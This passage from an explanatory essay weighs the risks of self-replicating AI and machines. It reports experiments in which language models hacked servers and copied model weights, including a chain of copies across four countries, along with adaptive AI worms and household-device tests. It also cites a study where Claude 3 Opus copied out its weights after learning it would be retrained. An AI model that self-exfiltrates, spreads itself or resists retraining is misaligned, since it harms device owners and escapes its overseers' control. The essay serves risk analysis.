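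A human who captures another human's seed faces a similar problem. The sender could have trained the AI to pretend to cooperate and then sabotage the captor's work, and the captor couldn't rule this out by asking it. That doubt might protect the sender even if the AI had no such training. It wouldn't protect the manufacturing designs, which the captor could read without the AI's help.

### When running an unknown AI might be worth the risk

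Turchin thinks people should sometimes run an alien program despite the danger. Suppose a civilisation has a 1 percent chance of surviving by itself, and finds an AI that has a 50 percent chance of saving it and a 50 percent chance of destroying it. Running the AI would make survival 50 times as likely. He suggests that well-meaning aliens might send such an AI because they know young civilisations often destroy themselves.

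The arithmetic is right, but running the AI improves a civilisation's chances only if the AI is more likely to save it than the civilisation is to survive unaided. For a civilisation with a 90 percent chance of surviving by itself, the same AI would cut that chance to 50 percent. A hostile sender would therefore want the finder to feel desperate, and Turchin's own list of baits includes a false warning of a terrible threat.

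Hostile senders may be rare. According to Cooper, Carl Sagan believed that any civilisation old enough to send powerful signals routinely must be peaceful. Turchin answers that a single hostile civilisation would be enough, because its message would spread by copying itself. That would require the copying to succeed repeatedly, and astronomers have not yet found any such message. Turchin thinks the best protection would be for civilisations to be very rare.

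A finder can also wait, since it can run a stored program later but can't undo running it. Turchin's argument is therefore strongest when disaster is close and the finder has no time to learn more about the program.

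## How close present machines are to replicating themselves

Some AI models can now copy themselves to another computer and start running there, at least in tests. This is software replication, and it uses computers that people have already built. A seed would also need material replication, which means building the computer, along with the mines, furnaces and power plants needed to make its parts. No existing machine comes close to doing that.

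In von Neumann's terms, an AI that copies its weights is duplicating a description and handing it to a constructor that already exists.

### Copying an AI to another computer

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, created RepliBench in 2025 to measure the skills that software replication requires. Its 20 groups of tasks cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, getting a copy to run and keeping it running. One task requires the model to pass an identity check, and another requires it to rent a cloud company's computers.

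The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 groups. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent. They were best at obtaining money and computing power, and weakest at installing a copy and keeping access to the computer it ran on.

RepliBench tests these skills separately and in simplified form. If replication took four steps, and a model had an independent 60 percent chance of completing each one, it would complete all four only 13 percent of the time.

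In May 2026, Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, instructed language models to carry out the whole sequence: break into a server, copy an AI's weights and supporting software onto it, and start the copy (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). Each server had one deliberate weakness and no defences. A run succeeded if the copy answered questions.

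| Model | Weights it copied | Successful runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 4 of 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 0 of 25 | 0% |

Claude and GPT had no access to their own weights, so they copied those of Qwen, a family of Chinese models that anyone can download. The highest score is therefore not strictly for self-replication. The table leaves out runs in which a model refused the task. Counting refusals as failures would lower GPT-5.4's rate from 33 to 15 percent, and Qwen3.5-122B's from 19 to 7 percent. But attackers can train refusals out of downloadable models, so the higher figures are a better guide to what attackers could achieve.

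Success rates are also rising quickly. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 percent of its runs, and the version released nine months later succeeded in 81 percent.

Copies could make more copies. In one trial, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a computer in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, and that copy made another in Finland, which made a third in India. The chain took 2 hours 41 minutes, and then the researchers stopped it.

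### Whether such copies could spread

Like Ivliev's nodes, AI copies multiply only if each leaves more than one working successor on average, and each copy must do this before somebody shuts it down. Qwen3.5-122B had a 6 percent success rate at the third step of a chain. At that rate, each copy would need at least 17 attempts to average more than one successor. If each attempt took an hour, this would take less than a day, whereas Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for organisations to detect an intruder.

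This calculation assumes a steady supply of suitable targets. In the experiment, the researchers told the model which server to attack. Outside the laboratory, it would have to find vulnerable servers with powerful enough processors, which Air and colleagues consider the main bottleneck.

In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly says that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network for every new copy would be very conspicuous. The files for Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes. O'Reilly also thinks the test servers were much easier targets than a real company's servers with even moderate monitoring.

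His objection holds for most companies, but it is weaker for the ones an AI would most need to reach. Companies with suitable processors often use them for AI, so they routinely move files of this size.

Larger models are harder to replicate because of their size and the computing power they need. Some of the most advanced may have more than 5 trillion parameters, or weights, according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026). At one byte each, 5 trillion parameters would fill 5 terabytes, about 42 times as much as Qwen3.5-122B. Jeff Watkins, an AI consultant, says in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos can't feasibly replicate itself at present because it needs so much computing power. He worries more about criminals using AI to speed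 up ordinary attacks.

Small models could spread to many more machines. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer) that uses AI to work out a different attack for each target. It runs the AI on the computers it has already taken over. Defenders can stop an ordinary worm by repairing the flaws it exploits, but an adaptive worm can look for others.

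Anthropic tested even cheaper hardware in October 2026. Nolan reports that its researchers split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the model, but together the boxes ran it slowly.

In a separate experiment, the researchers released an AI worm on a test network of eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. Of the downloadable models they tried, only the larger GLM-5.2 completed every step, reaching all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models could do individual steps but not the whole sequence. Anthropic estimated that a small model would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

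Neither experiment showed an AI spreading across real TV boxes, because the model on the boxes didn't copy itself and the worm ran on cloud computers. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the researchers had told the worm to spread and had left its targets without passwords. His objection is a good reason not to treat the experiment as proof that such a worm would work today, but a weaker reason to dismiss the forecast, because criminals have been taking over poorly secured household devices for years, as The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) points out.

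When small models left notes for later copies of themselves, their success rate at setting up a new copy rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones. This supports the worry that notes could change a seed's AI even if its weights were fixed.

An AI that is able to replicate itself may not try to. By late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found no model attempting it spontaneously. But Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent for a control. A seed's AI might likewise try to escape if it learned that a captor planned to retrain it.

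### Printing a motor

Material replication is much less advanced. Ellery's group at Carleton University in Canada has focused on electric motors, because a machine that can make motors can make many of the moving parts of another machine. *Experiments in 3D Printing Electric Motors* (Ellery, Elaskri and colleagues, 2025) describes printing the parts of a motor and assembling them by hand.

Researchers printed a motor's rotor, the part that turns, from a commercial plastic containing iron particles. They made the permanent magnets by binder jetting, in which a printer glues layers of powder together, and formed the coils from layers of material. This is progress towards a printable motor, but a lunar machine would have to make its own printing materials and assemble the parts without human help.

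The larger gap is in active electronics, the components that switch or amplify electrical signals. In an earlier interview for Live Science's *Self-Replicating 3D Printers Could Build Moon Bases, Fight Global Warming*, Ellery said he expected to have a working printed motor within months but thought the electronics would probably take much longer. The 2025 experiments still dealt with motors. For the electronics, he plans to use vacuum tubes, which are much simpler to make than chips.

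In October 2025, Ellery wrote that adding asteroid material to lunar resources would allow full physical closure. His approach relies on choosing simple technology over sophisticated technology. That may work for a factory, but the added mass is a problem for a seed. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has about 80 billion transistors. If a one-gram vacuum tube replaced each transistor, the tubes for a single chip would weigh 80,000 tons, about 180 times the mass of Freitas's whole SEED.

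Analogue circuits could do some of the same work with far fewer components, and Ellery's factory would not need a large language model. But electronics that a machine can make more easily will probably run a less capable AI.

*Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020) proposes a probe that avoids this problem by not copying its electronics. The probe would weigh less than 100 kg, not counting the parts it carries for its copies, and would have about 18 square metres of solar panels. A robotic arm would scoop up material and later assemble the new probe. The probe would print its mechanical parts from metal clay, a mixture of metal powder and binder that becomes solid metal when heated.

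Each new probe's main electronics would come from a fixed stock of "vitamins" (parts the probe cannot make itself) brought from Earth. A probe that left with five sets could therefore never have more than five working descendants. The design exists only on paper, but it is a realistic picture of what an early replicating probe might look like.

### Why a few missing percent matter

The NASA study of 1980 assumed that a replicating factory could reach about 90 to 96 percent closure. The parts it could not make would have to be supplied from outside each time it copied itself.

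Suppose a 100-ton factory on the Moon can make 96 percent of its own mass. The other 4 tons are chips, sensors, precision bearings and other parts that it can't make, so 100 tons of these parts shipped from Earth would be enough for 25 new factories. The table shows what the same shipment would allow at other levels of closure.

| Closure by mass | Parts from Earth per copy | Copies from a 100-ton shipment | Doublings before the parts run out |
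|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 tons | 10 | 3.5 |
| 96% | 4 tons | 25 | 4.7 |
| 99% | 1 ton | 100 | 6.7 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 ton | 1,000 | 10 |

Even if these factories made 99.9 percent of their mass from local material, they couldn't come close to runaway replication, because turning the asteroid belt into factories would take about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ tons of parts from Earth. This dependence on Earth has the same effect as a supply kill switch that a sender might add on purpose, but it exists because engineers haven't yet found a way to remove it.

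Percentages by mass can be misleading because chips are light. If a 100-ton factory could make everything except 10 kg of chips, its closure would be 99.99 percent, but it still couldn't build a working copy of itself. Their low mass also makes the need for chips less of an obstacle to a captor, since 10 tons would be enough for 1,000 factories, and a state with its own chip industry might not need to steal any.

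Making the chips on site would remove the limit but require a much bigger factory. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016) explains that chip-making equipment would be expensive to launch and would take up much of the factory's resources each time the factory copied itself. The paper proposes starting with a simpler system that can't fully replicate and improving it over several generations. It predicts that after a couple of decades of progress in robotics, robots could build chip-making machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth.

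If closure rose gradually, the protection would also disappear gradually. Each improvement would let the same shipment support more copies, and there might be no obvious moment to stop and reconsider.

### A metallurgist's objections

In *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026), Peter Marinko, a metallurgist in Sweden, accepts that the laws of physics allow such machines. He doubts whether a probe could carry out all the industrial processes it would need before its own parts wore out. He thinks this is the hardest part of replication and that most discussions of replicating probes skip it.

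Separating the useful elements in an asteroid from the rest is much harder than digging up the ore. On Earth, this separation usually depends on gravity, water or air. Magnets and electric fields might work in space, but nobody has shown this on an industrial scale, and they work poorly on fine, clinging dust.

Readers replied that a probe could use magnets to collect iron and nickel, which some asteroids contain as metal, and could spin its equipment to create artificial gravity. These are good answers for iron and nickel, but a factory also needs many elements that don't come as lumps of metal.

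Marinko also asks how a probe would insulate its wires. Nearly all electrical insulation on Earth is plastic made mainly from oil. Glass and ceramics can insulate too, but they are brittle and hard to apply to thin wires. Readers pointed out that some meteorites are 3 to 5 percent organic material, and that a factory could make methane from carbon and water, then use it to make more complicated chemicals.

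That covers the raw material but not the equipment. Marinko had asked for a flowsheet for even one simple metal, meaning a step-by-step account of everything that goes into and comes out of the process. One reader wrote that drawing flowsheets should be no problem, but nobody supplied one.

The readers had the fewest suggestions about chips. One who appeared to work in the industry called chips by far the biggest obstacle and said that manufacturers would need a completely different process, such as printing them. Space does provide the vacuum that chip-making requires. Another reader suggested a factory ship that travels from star to star making ordinary probes until it runs out of the parts it can't replace.

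Marinko's last objection is that a machine sent to another star would age on the way, and so would its repair equipment. The Voyagers have lasted about 50 years, helped by backup systems and by having instruments switched off, but an interstellar journey could take tens of thousands of years. Radiation damages materials, and atoms slowly migrate through solder joints and thin films even when a machine is switched off.

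One reader suggested that a coating of ice could block some of the radiation, but it wouldn't stop the slow changes inside the parts. Another reader noted that older chips withstand radiation better than newer ones because their features are larger. A long-lived seed might therefore need simple electronics, which would again limit how capable its AI could be.

Marinko's objections show that a design needs more than a list of available elements, but they don't prove that material replication is impossible. As several readers pointed out, living cells make their own parts from simple chemicals, although they don't make computer chips. Until someone demonstrates the processes a seed would need, estimates of when one will be possible, including Ivliev's 50 to 200 years, are mostly guesses.

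### Putting AI in orbit

Companies may put valuable AI models into space much sooner than that. In January 2026, SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to one million satellites that would work as data centres. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted in February that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within two to three years. Google has announced a smaller test, with two prototype satellites due to launch by early 2027.

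The first working hardware was far more modest. In May 2025, a Chinese group launched 12 satellites able to run an AI model with 8 billion parameters. That November, the American company Starcloud launched a satellite with a single H100 chip, which it used to run one of Google's Gemma models and train a very small language model. These missions showed that AI can run in orbit, but a thief would have had little reason to steal Gemma's weights, which anyone can download for free.

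The most valuable models need much more memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so holding 5 trillion parameters at one byte each would take at least 63 of them, which would use about 44 kilowatts at 700 watts per chip. Musk has described satellites that provide 100 kilowatts of computing power per ton, so if SpaceX can build them, a one-ton satellite could hold a complete copy of one of today's largest models.

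Musk has also predicted that Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, will be the first von Neumann machine, and he has written about Moon bases that would grow by themselves. A robot that helps assemble another robot still depends on factories for its chips, motors and batteries, and a lunar base would have the same closure problem as Ellery's factory.

### Which danger comes first

If these plans succeed, spacecraft worth capturing will be in orbit long before any spacecraft can copy itself. An orbital data centre would carry no factory and no instructions for building one, but it could hold an AI, the part of a seed that a human captor might want most. Other spacecraft could reach the data centre, and an attacker could also try to break into it over the radio link it would need to serve its customers.

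Someone who seized a data-centre satellite might still not get the model's weights. An AI chip's working memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so the captor would have to keep the satellite running or find the key to its encrypted storage. An operator could also split a model among several satellites, so that one capture would expose only part of the weights. Orbital data centres would add little to the danger if the same weights are easier to steal on Earth, as they may be for a seed.

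Runaway copying doesn't require a machine that can build machines, and this is the strongest reason to doubt that capture will come first. Software can multiply on existing computers, and models have done this on test networks. If Anthropic's forecast is right, small models could be spreading across household devices before any company has put its best model into orbit. Anthropic expects the number of copies to double every few days, although they would eventually run out of vulnerable devices.

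The order looks more secure for material replication. A runaway replicator in the asteroid belt would need chips, furnaces and a way to make both, and Borgue and Hein's probe would run out of electronics after a handful of copies. AI could speed up development by helping to design simpler chips and better industrial processes, but engineers would still have to build and test the equipment.

The two dangers could also occur together. If a captor stole an AI and ran it on computers connected to the internet, it might copy itself elsewhere. The captor would then have lost control of it too, and the original owner would have no single machine to recover or switch off.
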